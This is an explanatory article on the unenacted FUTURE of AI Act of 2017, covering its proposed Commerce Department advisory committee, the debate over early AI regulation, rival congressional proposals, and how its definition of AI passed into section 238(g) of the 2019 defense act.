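# The FUTURE of AI Act of 2017: a US bill for a federal advisory committee on artificial intelligence

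## What the bill proposed

The FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017, a bill in the US Congress that never became law, would have required the Secretary of Commerce to set up a committee of outside experts on artificial intelligence (AI). FUTURE stands for "Fundamentally Understanding The Usability and Realistic Evolution". The committee would have had 19 voting members. It would have studied how AI would affect the economy, jobs, privacy and the law, and recommended what the government should do in response.

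Senators Maria Cantwell (Democrat, Washington), Todd Young (Republican, Indiana) and Ed Markey (Democrat, Massachusetts) introduced the bill on 12 December 2017. On the same day, Representatives John Delaney (Democrat, Maryland) and Pete Olson (Republican, Texas) introduced it in the House with five other members. Delaney and Olson co-chaired the House AI Caucus, an informal group of members interested in the subject. The U.S. Senate's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017), numbered S. 2217, and the U.S. House of Representatives' bill of the same name (2017), numbered H.R. 4625, differ only in punctuation and capital letters. Such pairs are called companion bills, and they let both chambers work on the same text at the same time.

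The bill's sponsors wrote in a joint statement that the United States had no federal policy on AI and that "no part of the federal government has ownership" of its advancement. Cantwell's office published the statement as *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Further Understand and Promote Development* (2017), and Young's office published it as *Young Introduces Bill to Promote and Understand the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The first claim is arguable, since the White House had published a report on AI in 2016. The sponsors also wrote that the bill would make the Department of Commerce responsible for leading government policy on AI, but the bill's text does not go that far. The Secretary of Commerce would have set up the committee, received its report and sent recommendations to Congress. The bill gives the department no authority over what other agencies do about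 AI.

### How bills move, and what an advisory committee is

Most bills in Congress never get a vote. A bill normally goes first to a standing committee, a panel of members that handles a given area of policy, and the committee's chair decides which bills it will consider. The committee may hold a hearing with witnesses, but the markup matters more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). At the markup, members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. The bill then needs floor time and a majority there, the other chamber's agreement to identical text, and the President's signature (or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto).

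The Senate sent S. 2217 to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day it was introduced, according to ProPublica's *S.2217* page. The House sent H.R. 4625 to six committees, with Energy and Commerce named first, while most House bills go to only one.

A Congress lasts two years, and bills that have not become law by the end of it do not carry over to the next, according to the Library of Congress' *Tip of the Congressional Iceberg Redux* (2020). A sponsor who still wants the measure has to introduce it again as a new bill. The 115th Congress ended on 3 January 2019, a little under thirteen months after the FUTURE of AI Act was introduced. Like any bill, it had a poor chance of becoming law from the start. Ballotpedia's *An analysis of legislation in the 115th Congress* (2019) counted 13,556 pieces of legislation introduced in those two years, of which 867 received a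 vote and 443, about 3 percent, became law.

The bill proposed a federal advisory committee, a panel that brings in people from outside government to advise an agency or the President. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, counted 1,021 such committees in fiscal year 2023, 58 percent of them required by statute. The 1972 act of that name sets the rules for these committees. Their membership must be fairly balanced in points of view. Their meetings and records are open to the public, with some exceptions. Each committee must file a charter before it can meet and again every two years. A designated federal officer calls the meetings, approves the agenda and must be present.

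The committee's advice would not be binding, and federal officials would decide what to do with it. An advisory committee can publish findings that embarrass an agency, but it cannot write a regulation, fine a company or order the agency to act.

### What the committee would have studied

The bill opens with a "sense of Congress", a formal statement of opinion, which lists four priorities for the committee's guidance:

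- promoting investment and innovation, to keep the United States competitive
- addressing the growth, restructuring or other changes that AI might bring to the workforce
- supporting the unbiased development and application of AI
- protecting the privacy of individuals

Clauses like this have no force of law even when the bill containing them passes, as the Congressional Research Service's *"Sense of" Resolutions and Provisions* (2016) explains. These four look like a compromise among people with different concerns, since the list covers those of both Young and Markey. In the sponsors' joint announcement, Young spoke of AI's ability to "drastically boost our economy", while Markey warned of "potentially broad negative impacts on our workforce and our privacy".

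The duties come later in the text, and there the verb is "shall". The committee had to advise the Secretary on AI, including ten named topics, and to study twelve questions, plus anything else it considered appropriate. The two lists overlap a good deal. Grouped by theme, they look like this:

| Theme | Topics for advice | Questions for study |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Competitiveness and investment; international cooperation and competition | How to create a climate for investment; the effects of AI on the economy, workforce and competitiveness |
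| Work and education | Retraining of displaced workers; science and technology education | Whether AI and robots will displace or create jobs, and how to get the most from any gains |
| Bias and ethics | Bias in machine learning; ethics training for technologists | How to identify and eliminate bias; whether and how to incorporate ethical standards |
| Law and privacy | Responsibility for violations of law by an AI system; compatibility of international regulations | Effects on privacy; whether AI is outpacing consumer protection law; how to modernize laws on data and privacy |
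| Spreading the benefits | Open sharing of data and research; opportunities in rural communities | How to make progress benefit all social and economic classes; how consultation with outside groups can help |
| Government's own use | Cost savings and simpler operations | How agencies use AI on large data sets; savings in areas such as health care and disaster recovery |

The study questions covered all four priorities, so the committee would have had to work on them even though the opening clause was not binding. The bill gave the most detail on bias, which the committee was to look for in the selection and processing of training data, in the diversity of AI development, and in how and where people deploy the systems. The bill left open whether AI would "displace or create" jobs, but the matching advice topic addressed displacement by suggesting that AI be used to retrain workers quickly.

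The ten topics for advice included who is liable when an AI system breaks the law, but none of the study questions covered this directly. The closest was whether AI has outpaced, or will outpace, consumer protection rules. Privacy was the subject of two study questions but was not a topic for advice. These gaps probably would not have mattered much in practice, because the advice list was open-ended and the committee could study whatever it liked.

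The committee would also have advised on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the bill describes as a notional future system at least as advanced as a person across cognitive, emotional and social behaviors. The bill lists AGI alongside narrow AI, meaning systems for specific applications such as translation or image recognition. The committee would therefore have had a clear mandate to advise the Commerce Secretary about human-level machines, but little direction on how to do so. None of the ten topics or twelve questions is specifically about AGI, and all of them would still make sense if only narrow AI were ever built.

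The bill put no duties on companies, so developers would not have had to test, register, disclose or report anything. The committee could not have imposed such duties either, because it would have had no power to make rules. Caleb Watney of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank that members of Congress consulted while writing the bill, had advised them against creating a commission with its own rulemaking authority, according to Nextgov's *Congress wants to set the stage for AI regs* (2017).

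The bill also did not explicitly direct the committee to study accidents or people losing control of advanced systems. The phrase "potential harmful outcomes" appears once, in the question about bias. The committee was free to study other matters, so it could have taken up accidents and loss of control or ignored them. The R Street Institute's *Washington's growing AI anxiety* pointed out that the bill also left out defense and cyber issues. Cybersecurity appears only in a list of government operations where AI might save money.

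### Members, money and powers

The Secretary of Commerce would have appointed all 19 voting members:

- five from universities or the research community
- six from private industry, at least one of them from a small business
- six from civil society, at least two of them from groups that advocate for civil liberties or civil rights
- two from labor organizations

The committee would have had 19 voting members, slightly more than usual. Stuessy and Marchsteiner give a median of 16 members for the 896 committees that the Congressional Research Service reviewed for fiscal year 2020. No group would have had enough seats to win a vote alone. The bill left the voting rule to the committee's own rules of procedure. Under a simple majority, ten votes would have carried a recommendation. Industry and academics would have had eleven seats together, and civil society and labor would have had eight.

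Members needed expertise in at least one of workforce development, ethics, privacy, AI or computer science, so a labor economist or a privacy lawyer with no technical background would have qualified. The Secretary also had to draw members from different parts of the country. Before making appointments, the Secretary had to seek advice from the chair and ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of both the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee, but these legislators could not veto the choices. The Secretary would also have picked the advisory committee's chairperson from its voting members.

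The bill reserved at least one nonvoting committee seat each for four departments (Labor, Education, Transportation and Justice) and four other bodies: the National Science Foundation, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (the government's measurement and standards agency), the Federal Trade Commission, and the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy from the White House. The Department of Defense is not on the list, which is consistent with the study questions not covering defense, but the Secretary of Commerce could have added it.

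The bill required the committee to meet in person at least twice a year and remotely at least once every two months. The committee could hold hearings, take testimony, host conferences, set up subcommittees, sign cooperative agreements with outside experts, and issue reports, guidelines and memoranda. It could also send recommendations to Congress and other agencies without going through the Secretary. Its listed powers did not include subpoenas, so it would have relied on voluntary testimony and documents, and any guidelines it issued would have been advisory.

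The bill appropriated no money and specified no amount for the committee, which would have relied on existing Department of Commerce funds. Members would have received travel expenses, but the bill made no provision for pay. The committee's costs would probably have been modest. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a Congressional Research Service study of committee costs, put the total for 1,009 committees in fiscal year 2015 at more than $367 million, an average of roughly $364,000 each.

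The committee could solicit and accept donations from private persons and non-federal entities to supplement its budget. It needed express permission to do so. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, explained in *Gifts of Goods and Services to the Government* (2002) that an agency generally may not accept gifts without statutory authority, because they would let it spend more than Congress had appropriated. The bill capped donations at half of what the committee spent in a fiscal year, and the department would have had to fund the rest. The clause did not bar donations from companies that develop AI.

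### The timetable

The committee would have had to submit its report to both the Secretary and Congress within 540 days of enactment. The Secretary would then have had 90 days after receiving the report to review it and send Congress any recommendations.

Even if the bill had become law on the day it was introduced, 12 December 2017, the committee could have delivered its findings to Congress as late as 5 June 2019, five months after the Congress that requested them had ended. If the committee had reported on that day, the Secretary's recommendations would have been due by 3 September 2019.

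The sponsors' announcement describes a committee "tasked with submitting recommendations within 18 months", which suggests that the period begins when the committee does. The bill allows almost the same time, 540 days, but counts it from enactment and sets no date by which the Secretary must have the committee running. Before the first meeting, the Secretary would have had to consult the four legislators, choose 19 people in the right proportions and file a charter. If that had taken six months, the committee would have had about a year left for its twelve questions, with a minimum of two meetings in person and six by video.

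## Was an advisory committee the right first step?

By July 2017, Cantwell was circulating a draft bill and looking for a Republican co-sponsor, according to Raw Story's *Dem senator seeks law to confront growing threat from artificial intelligence* (2017). The draft already described a board that would advise the Secretary of Commerce without ordering action or prescribing policy. Over the following year, hardly anyone argued that the government already knew enough about AI, but some critics wanted a body with more power, and others doubted that one committee could study so much at once.

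### The case for learning first

The sponsors expected AI to change the economy a great deal and, for different reasons, wanted expert advice before the government acted. On 12 December 2017, the day the bill was introduced, Young told a Senate subcommittee hearing on machine learning about studies suggesting that AI could raise US economic growth from 2.6 percent to 4.6 percent by 2035. He also asked the witnesses what an advisory committee should look at, according to the printed record of the hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Digital Decision-Making* (2019). Delaney also expected the effect to be positive overall. In the announcement from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, he compared AI to the steam engine and the transistor, but added that "big disruptions also create new policy needs".

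Markey backed the same bill out of concern about lost jobs and privacy. At the hearing he asked about children's privacy and brought up Aristotle, a voice-controlled AI baby monitor that the toy company Mattel had cancelled after an outcry. An advisory committee suited both camps, since they didn't have to agree in advance on what it would recommend.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, called the bill "very thoughtful and timely" and said gaining expertise was critical to making wise policy. The sponsors printed this praise in their own announcement, so it is weak evidence of what other experts thought.

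*AI Legislation Languishes in Congress*, Alexandra Berge's column for the National Defense Industrial Association, a defense trade group, made the argument at more length. Misunderstanding AI does more damage in Congress than among the public because Congress makes policy. Berge argued that Congress's "knowledge deficit" was slowing legislation, weakening the country against its competitors and possibly exposing citizens to unforeseen consequences. She wanted private companies on the committee because they had far more money and opportunity for research than the government. That advantage would also have made it easy for them to steer the committee's advice, and the bill's main protection was to give industry only six of the 19 votes.

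BSA, the software industry's association, wrote in support of the bill in March 2018. Its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, had told senators at the December hearing that forcing companies to give source code or algorithms to a government agency would raise serious competitive concerns. The committee could have recommended such a rule but not imposed it, so BSA risked little by supporting the bill. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, also welcomed the bill, pointing out that China, Canada and Japan already had AI strategies and calling for an American one (ITIF, 2017).

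### Why R Street opposed early rules

Caleb Watney of R Street advised the sponsors against a commission that could write its own rules, and he gave Nextgov three reasons. First, nobody knew how AI would develop, or how fast, so he thought the chance of any specific regulation having its intended effect was "very, very small". Second, a ban in the United States or the European Union might push development to other countries, including China. Third, many federal agencies and members of Congress did not fully understand what AI could do. But he wanted tighter rules for government use of AI than for private use, because a biased system can do far more harm when it helps decide who gets a tax audit or who gets bail.

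Several witnesses at the December hearing made a similar argument. MeriTalk reported that Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, saw no reason for specialized AI regulation "at this time". He said that existing regulators could adjust their rules for the sectors they already oversaw. In written answers to the Senate Commerce Committee, Castro said that an employer that uses an algorithm to discriminate by race is still breaking the Civil Rights Act. Some existing laws therefore already applied to companies using AI, which strengthens the case for waiting.

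Watney's point about ignorance is strongest against detailed rules for particular techniques. It is weaker against a rule such as a right to appeal to a human when software rejects a loan application, which makes sense however the software works. Castro also opposed that kind of rule, but because of its cost, an objection that would apply even if everyone understood the technology. He argued that a lender would have to keep staff to hear appeals, while a foreign competitor might not.

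The R Street Institute also had doubts about the committee. It praised the sponsors' moderation but argued that 19 people, only five of them academics, could not deal properly with more than a dozen subjects in a year and a half. It suggested separate committees in different agencies, such as one at the Department of Justice on risk assessment and one at the Department of Labor on displaced workers. It also wanted Congress to revive its own technology research office, the Office of Technology Assessment, which lost its funding in 1995 but still exists in law.

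The criticism about breadth seems mostly right. A committee with no appropriation and as few as two in-person meetings a year would have struggled to study all of its questions in depth, even with the subcommittees and agreements with outside experts that the bill allowed, and even if its members from industry or civil society knew a great deal about AI. R Street conceded that its own plan risked some duplication, and separate committees might also have missed problems that cut across agencies, such as bias.

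### The case for a regulator

The lawyer John Frank Weaver (2018), in *Everything Is Not Terminator*, called the bill "a useful first step" but wanted Congress to go on to create an Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Agency. He compared the proposed committee with a White House subcommittee on machine learning that had existed since May 2016: neither could regulate, but the new committee would have a much broader remit and could recommend legislation. Weaver hoped that one of its recommendations would lead to the agency's creation, or that Congress would amend the bill to regulate AI directly.

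He said little about how such an agency would avoid the mistakes that Watney feared. His closest answer was a suggestion that Congress let the agency revise the key terms in its founding law. That would help with rules that went out of date, but not with rules that were bad from the start.

Weaver also asked why the sponsors had chosen the Department of Commerce. He thought the choice was defensible but saw arguments for Justice, which has more expertise in civil rights and the courts; Labor, because of possible job losses; and Defense, which already funds advanced research through DARPA. He wanted the voting members to include programmers and lawyers, who could help work out what legislation was needed, and admitted in a footnote that he was biased. Members of both groups could have qualified under the bill, but it reserved no seats for them.

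The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, asked Congress to go further than the bill. In a letter for the December hearing, it wrote that "Congress must regulate AI to ensure accountability and transparency". It cited systems already in use: algorithms that help set criminal sentences, secret risk scores for travelers at the US border, and a rating system for young tennis players that could affect their scholarship chances.

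EPIC's letter does not mention the FUTURE of AI Act. A separate EPIC notice, *Support for Bills Establishing Oversight of AI Grows in Congress*, described the bill alongside a plan by Senator Brian Schatz and recalled EPIC's campaign for algorithmic transparency, meaning openness about how automated decisions are made. In the notice, EPIC showed interest in both proposals but endorsed neither. It also called the planned bodies "oversight committees", but Cantwell's committee would have had no power to inspect a system or demand an explanation.

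### Three rival designs

Members of Congress put forward three other plans between December 2017 and March 2018. They differed from the FUTURE of AI Act in who would choose the members, what they would study and who would get the results:

| Proposal | Who would appoint | What it would study | Who would get the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUTURE of AI Act | Secretary of Commerce | Economy, work, bias, privacy, law and government use | Secretary of Commerce and Congress |
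| Schatz's planned commission | Schatz did not say | Ethical questions about AI, alongside coordinating federal agencies | Schatz did not say |
| AI JOBS Act | No panel; the Secretary of Labor would prepare a report | Effects on jobs, skills and different groups of workers | The House and Senate committees responsible for education and labor |
| National Security Commission on AI, as introduced | Secretary of Defense and leaders of the two Armed Services Committees | National security, including competitiveness, research and military risks | President and Congress |

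Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, announced his plan for an independent federal commission at the December hearing. It would be a resource and coordinating body for the 16 or more agencies that govern the use of AI. He warned that without one, the country risked "bureaucratic turf wars" and inconsistent rules. The commission would also consider hard ethical cases. For example, employers cannot legally ask applicants about their religion, but they can use software that infers it from social media. R Street expected industry and the political right to resist the commission as a new agency for AI, although Schatz had not said that it would make rules.

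Schatz and Watney came close to agreeing on the government's own use of AI. Schatz said the government should not buy or use an AI system if it could not explain what the system does, and Watney also wanted stricter standards for public agencies. A bill limited to that use might have won support from both sides, but under the FUTURE of AI Act, the committee would only have studied the subject.

Representative Darren Soto, a Democrat from Florida, introduced the AI JOBS Act on 18 January 2018 with eleven colleagues from both parties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI JOBS Act of 2018* (2018) would have given the Secretary of Labor one year to report on which industries would use more AI, whether it would enhance workers or replace them, what skills people would need over the next two decades and which groups were most at risk. This was close to the narrow, agency-based work that R Street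 preferred. The Secretary would have had to consult schools, companies, think tanks and other agencies, but the list did not name labor unions, for which the FUTURE of AI Act reserved two seats. In a statement from ITIF (2018), Castro praised the bill's "level-headed steps". The bill went no further than a House subcommittee, according to LegiScan's *AI JOBS Act of 2018* (2018).

Only the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence became law. Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican who chaired the House Armed Services subcommittee on emerging threats, introduced it as a separate bill on 20 March 2018. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018), the Secretary of Defense would choose three of the 11 members. The chair and the senior minority member of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees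 would choose two each, so the minority party would fill four seats. The bill set aside up to $10 million from the defense budget, and anyone who did not make their appointments within 90 days would lose the right to make them. The FUTURE of AI Act had no comparable deadline and left every appointment to one Cabinet secretary.

Stefanik planned from the start to add her proposal to the annual defense policy act, according to the Washington Examiner's *House lawmaker pitches new AI commission to brief Trump*. Her separate bill never got past subcommittee referrals (ProPublica, *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018*, 2018), but President Trump signed the defense act containing the commission on 13 August 2018. The final version of the commission had 15 members and kept the $10 million (Edwards, *FY 2019 NDAA to Authorize $10M for AI National Security Commission*,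 2018). The Pentagon picked two members, Inside Defense reported, and the Department of Commerce and congressional leaders picked the rest. Representative Frank Pallone, for example, chose the former communications regulator Mignon Clyburn (Multichannel News, *Mignon Clyburn Named to Artificial Intelligence Commission*). In a signing statement, the White House objected that the law placed the commission "in the executive branch".

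The commission had a narrower scope than Cantwell's committee. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the commission would consider ethics and data sharing, but in the context of defense and national security. It was also slow to start, despite its funding and deadlines. The law called for the commission to deliver a first report by February 2019 and finish its work by October 2020, according to C4ISRNET's *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019). The commission began work in March 2019 and published its final report two years later. Cantwell's committee would have had less money and more subjects to cover, so its 540-day deadline looks optimistic.

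### Where the sides part

The deepest disagreement was over whether to delay regulation until AI was better understood. Watney was thinking mainly about future AI, while EPIC was thinking about systems that were already affecting people. Both could be right, since a government can regulate a sentencing algorithm without knowing what AI will look like in ten years. Records of wrongful decisions by existing systems would help show the harm done by waiting. Europe's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018, offers a partial test of the harm done by regulating, because it gives people rights over some automated decisions. If those rights made European lenders give up on AI or lose business to foreign rivals, that would support Watney and Castro. If lenders kept using AI and the rights helped people correct mistakes, that would support EPIC. The effects of these rights would be hard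 to isolate, though, because the law covers much else besides AI.

Both sides also seem to have assumed that there was time. Felten told senators that general AI was "not close", and Weaver did not expect it soon either. Faster progress would make waiting riskier, but it would also make early rules less likely to fit the technology.

Weaver's hopes for the bill depended on advice turning into law. There was already some reason to doubt that it would, because the Obama administration had published three studies on AI in 2016, and a year later the sponsors were complaining that the country had no federal AI policy. The National Security Commission did better. Congress put many of its early recommendations into the defense act for fiscal year 2021, and by December 2024 the government had carried out roughly a fifth of all the commission's recommendations. That is a respectable record for a body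 with no power of its own, but it helped that Congress passes a defense act every year. A fair test of the commission's influence would check whether legislators were already planning each measure before the commission recommended it.

The choice of department mattered mainly because its Secretary would pick the members. Commerce was a natural choice if the main concern was competitiveness, and it also houses the National Institute of Standards and Technology. But choosing it might have given too little weight to workers and civil rights. Gin, writing on the blog Patent Docs, noted that the FUTURE of AI Act and the AI JOBS Act would have had Commerce and Labor study overlapping questions, and was curious to see how differently the two would respond. Their reports on jobs would have shown how much the choice of department matters, but neither bill passed.

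## The bill's definition of AI and its path into law

The committee never met, but most of the bill's definition of AI became law in August 2018, about eight months after the sponsors introduced the bill. Congress included a reworked version of the definition in that month's defense act, and federal guidance still refers to that version.

### What the bill counted as AI

The definition has five parts. In the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, "artificial intelligence" includes:

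- systems that cope with "varying and unpredictable circumstances" and need no "significant human oversight", or that get better at their tasks by learning from experience
- systems that think like humans, such as neural networks and cognitive architectures (programs modeled on a theory of how the mind works)
- systems that act like humans, such as those that can pass the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text with a hidden partner and guesses whether it is a person or a computer
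- a set of techniques, including machine learning, that "seek to approximate some cognitive task"
- systems that act rationally, such as software agents and robots that perceive, plan and act to achieve goals

A system counts as AI under the bill if it fits any one part of the definition. Because the definition uses "includes" rather than "means", a system that fits none of the parts might also count.

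Under the first part of the definition, AI systems may exist in software, hardware or "other contexts not yet contemplated", and may solve tasks that require human-like abilities such as perception or planning. In general, the more human-like a system is within its tasks, the more it is considered to use AI. This makes AI a matter of degree, which is reasonable as a description of the field but awkward in a law, where a system either falls under a rule or doesn't.

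The bill defines narrow AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI) separately. Its four examples of narrow AI are strategic games, translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition. It describes AGI as a "notional future" system that would match a person in thinking and in emotional and social behavior.

The bill would have let the committee revise any of these definitions as it saw fit. The definitions applied only within the bill, so the committee would mainly have been changing its own subject matter, though letting an advisory body rewrite part of a statute is still odd. Weaver called the clause "foresighted" because AI was developing quickly.

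### What came from the White House report

The drafters took much of this definition from *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a National Science and Technology Council report that the Obama White House published in October 2016. The report summarized a scheme from a popular textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who sorted AI into systems that think like humans, act like humans, think rationally or act rationally. Three of the definition's five parts are categories from that list, with nearly all the same examples. The bill and the report, for instance, both list the same seven activities through which rational robots achieve their goals, in the same order, from perception to acting.

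The bill's definition of narrow AI repeats the report's wording and its four examples. Its definition of AGI is almost as close, but the report compared the machine with a person across "the full range of cognitive tasks", and the bill added emotional and social behaviors, which makes its definition harder to meet. A system that could do any scientist's job but was very bad at comforting a friend might be AGI under the report and would not be under the bill.

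The drafters also left out systems that think rationally. The report's examples of these were logic solvers, inference and optimization. Leaving them out probably made little difference, because a program that plans delivery routes, for example, could still count as a technique that approximates a cognitive task.

The first part of the bill's definition, on autonomous or learning systems, and the fourth, on techniques, have no counterpart in the White House report's summary of the textbook. Any later text that shares the wording of those parts therefore probably did not get it from the report.

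### From the bill to the defense act

The 2018 definition is in section 238(g) of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2019. It also has five parts, but they do not match the bill's one to one:

| FUTURE of AI Act, December 2017 | Section 238(g), August 2018 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1, first sentence: autonomous or learning systems | Paragraph 1 | Systems that learn must improve "when exposed to data sets" |
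| Part 1, later sentences: software, hardware or other contexts; tasks requiring human-like abilities | Paragraph 2 | The description became a separate test; the "more human-like" sentence is gone |
| Parts 2 and 3: systems that think or act like humans | Paragraph 3 | One paragraph, for systems "designed to" do either; the Turing test is gone |
| Part 4: techniques that approximate a cognitive task | Paragraph 4 | "Seek to" became "designed to" |
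| Part 5: systems that act rationally | Paragraph 5 | Now systems "designed to" act rationally |
| Narrow AI, AGI and the revision clause | Not in section 238(g) | Dropped |

Most of these changes are minor edits, but two affect the meaning. With the words "designed to", the definition depends more on what a machine's makers intended, which is easier to establish, than on what the machine does. The new second paragraph makes the definition broader. In the bill, the sentence about human-like tasks described systems that worked without much oversight or learned from experience. Under the defense act, a system that solves such tasks counts even if it does neither.

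Two other bills from early 2018 help to show how the definition reached section 238(g). The AI JOBS Act, which Soto introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 18 January, also used the textbook categories. But it kept "think rationally", and its last item was systems that "automate or replicate intelligent behavior", a phrase from the 2016 report. It does not mention unpredictable circumstances. The bill seems to draw directly on the report, so it was probably not a step on the way to section 238(g).

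The definition in section 238(g) probably came from Stefanik's bill for a national security commission. The text she introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 20 March 2018 already has all five paragraphs of the section, except that "decisionmaking" is one word. The same paragraphs appear in the Senate version, the U.S. Congress' *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018), which Joni Ernst and Catherine Cortez Masto introduced on 9 May.

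The definition therefore had its final form 14 weeks after the FUTURE of AI Act appeared. The two bills' wording is too similar to be a coincidence, since both use the phrase about varying and unpredictable circumstances and list the same six human-like abilities in the same order. But the texts don't show how this happened. Stefanik's staff may have copied the wording, or the lawyers who draft bills for members may have reused it. Both bills could also have drawn on an earlier text, since Cantwell was already circulating a draft in July 2017.

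The 2017 bill is easy to miss in histories of the definition. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook from the policy group Aspen Digital, dates the first legal definition of AI in Congress to the 2018 defense act. Its chapter on that law, *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* (Dalton), gives 13 April 2018 as the day the definition was introduced. The handbook may well be right about enacted law, but most of the wording was before Congress four months earlier, in the 2017 bill. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) correctly traces the act's section 238(g) to Russell and Norvig, though their ideas seem to have reached it through a White House report and then that bill, which failed.

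### A calculator, a toy and an AI agent

It is hard to find software that the definition clearly excludes. Gerke and Feldman's *The Tricky Task of Defining AI in the Law* (November 2018) uses the example of a pocket calculator. A calculator does arithmetic as people do, only better, so on a loose reading it acts like a human. The bill weakened that reading somewhat by giving passing the Turing test as its example of acting like a human. A calculator more plausibly counts as AI under section 238(g) of the 2018 law, which has no such example and whose second paragraph covers hardware that solves tasks requiring human-like cognition, as long division arguably does.

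Weaver's example was the Magic 8 Ball, a toy that shows a random stock answer when shaken. He thought a good lawyer could argue that it met the first part of the bill's definition, since it answers whatever people ask without supervision. A judge could at least have used the bill's sentence about degrees of AI to call the toy barely intelligent. Section 238(g) omits that sentence but keeps the wording that could cover the toy.

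A present-day AI agent, in which a large language model works toward a goal over many steps and uses tools such as a web browser, fits all five parts of both definitions. It is built on a neural network trained by machine learning, converses like a person, and handles situations its makers did not foresee. It is also a software agent, which both definitions mention by name. Dalton asks whether current language models fit comfortably into a definition that predates them, and they seem to fit easily. The problem is that the definition may also cover calculators.

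The bill's separate categories work less well for an agent that writes code, translates contracts and plans trips. Such an agent is not confined to specific application areas, so it is hardly narrow AI. It may also fall well short of a person in emotional and social behavior, so it need not be AGI. The 2016 report had treated narrow AI as separate problems, each needing its own methods, whose solutions were not expected to generalize. Legislators have since had to fill the gap. As Cavello and colleagues describe, the EU's AI Act defines "general-purpose" AI, and newer laws in California and New York use the terms "foundation model" and "frontier model".

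### Does the breadth matter?

Gerke and Feldman criticized the definitions of AI in the FUTURE of AI Act, the AI JOBS Act and Stefanik's commission bill. They argued that nobody can prove that a machine thinks, and that what a neural network does is closer to fitting a line to data than to thinking. They also argued that nobody can verify that a system acts rationally without knowing what the best action was. They concluded that the tests of thinking and acting rationally were too narrow, and that "acting humanly" was too broad.

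The objection that one part of the definition is too narrow is weak, because a system that fails that part can still qualify under another. The objection that a part is broad enough to include a calculator is more serious, because anything that meets one part meets the whole definition.

Dalton, who leads technology and cybersecurity policy at the R Street Institute, has a similar complaint about section 238(g). The section has no thresholds, so it is unclear how much human oversight is "significant", and its paragraph on techniques could cover basic statistical models. He worries about "AI washing", in which people label ordinary software as AI to win money or prestige. He also sees advantages for the Pentagon, because the definition covers new techniques without an amendment and lets the official in charge of AI oversee many kinds of project.

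Other countries have defined AI no better. Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wayne Law Review, 2025) collected 100 legal and policy definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions that would count a dollar-store calculator as AI, and another third had no definition.

Schuett compared existing definitions of AI, including section 238(g), with six requirements for a good legal definition. Schuett found that they covered too much, left out some risky systems and were too vague. It was debatable whether people could understand and apply them, and the only requirement they clearly met was flexibility. Schuett advised regulators to avoid relying on the term AI and instead name the techniques, uses or capabilities that cause the risk, such as facial recognition.

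That is good advice for a regulator, but the bill would have set up a study committee. Schuett demands precision partly because of the American vagueness doctrine, under which a law is invalid if people have to guess what it forbids or requires, and the FUTURE of AI Act put no duties on the public. A broad definition might have led the committee to waste an afternoon on calculators, whereas a narrow one might have steered it away from a technology that turned out to matter. Weaver defended the breadth for similar reasons, noting that people stopped treating chess as a mark of intelligence once computers became good at it. He expected Congress to tighten the definition later. Weitzel also doubts that any single definition will work in every field.

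The defense act falls somewhere in between. Section 238 did not regulate AI companies, but Dalton writes that it justified billions of dollars in funding. When funding depends on the label "AI", people have a reason to apply it too broadly. The FUTURE of AI Act appropriated no money, so it gave them much less reason to do so.

In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2020), Krafft, Young and colleagues suspected that policymakers define AI by comparing it with people, which might lead them to neglect systems already in use. In 2019 they surveyed two groups of AI researchers (final samples of 98 and 86) and examined 40 policy documents from governments, companies and other organizations. In the second survey, 65 percent of the researchers preferred example definitions based on ideal or rational thought and behavior. Among the policy definitions, 57 percent emphasized likeness to humans.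 Fifteen of the 40 documents did not define AI.

Krafft and colleagues drew their documents from an inventory of AI ethics guidelines and do not identify the FUTURE of AI Act as one of them, so their percentages are not a finding about the bill. Still, the bill's wording fits the pattern. As a rough check, they counted the definitions that contain the word "human", which appears five times in the bill's definition of AI and three times in section 238(g). But the bill's study questions were about jobs, bias, privacy and other current concerns, so the references to humans in the definition do not seem to have distracted its drafters from them.

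### Which definition the government uses now

Krafft and colleagues recommended a definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted in 2019. Congress followed it closely in the National AI Initiative Act, enacted on 1 January 2021. That law defines AI as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by humans and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments. Under this definition, the system need not think or act like a person, but it must turn what it perceives into models and draw inferences from them, which a pocket calculator does not do.

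The older definition stayed in force, so the government now has two. Apart from the defense act itself, Cavello and colleagues' handbook identifies two places where section 238(g) is still in use:

- the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which Congress passed inside that year's defense act
- memorandum M-25-21, the White House budget office's April 2025 guidance on how federal agencies use AI

Presidents Biden and Trump instead used the National AI Initiative Act's definition in six executive orders between 2023 and 2025. Members of Congress use either that definition or the one in section 238(g) in their bills, and sometimes both. One Senate bill in the 2023–2024 Congress adopted the newer definition and added all five paragraphs of section 238(g).

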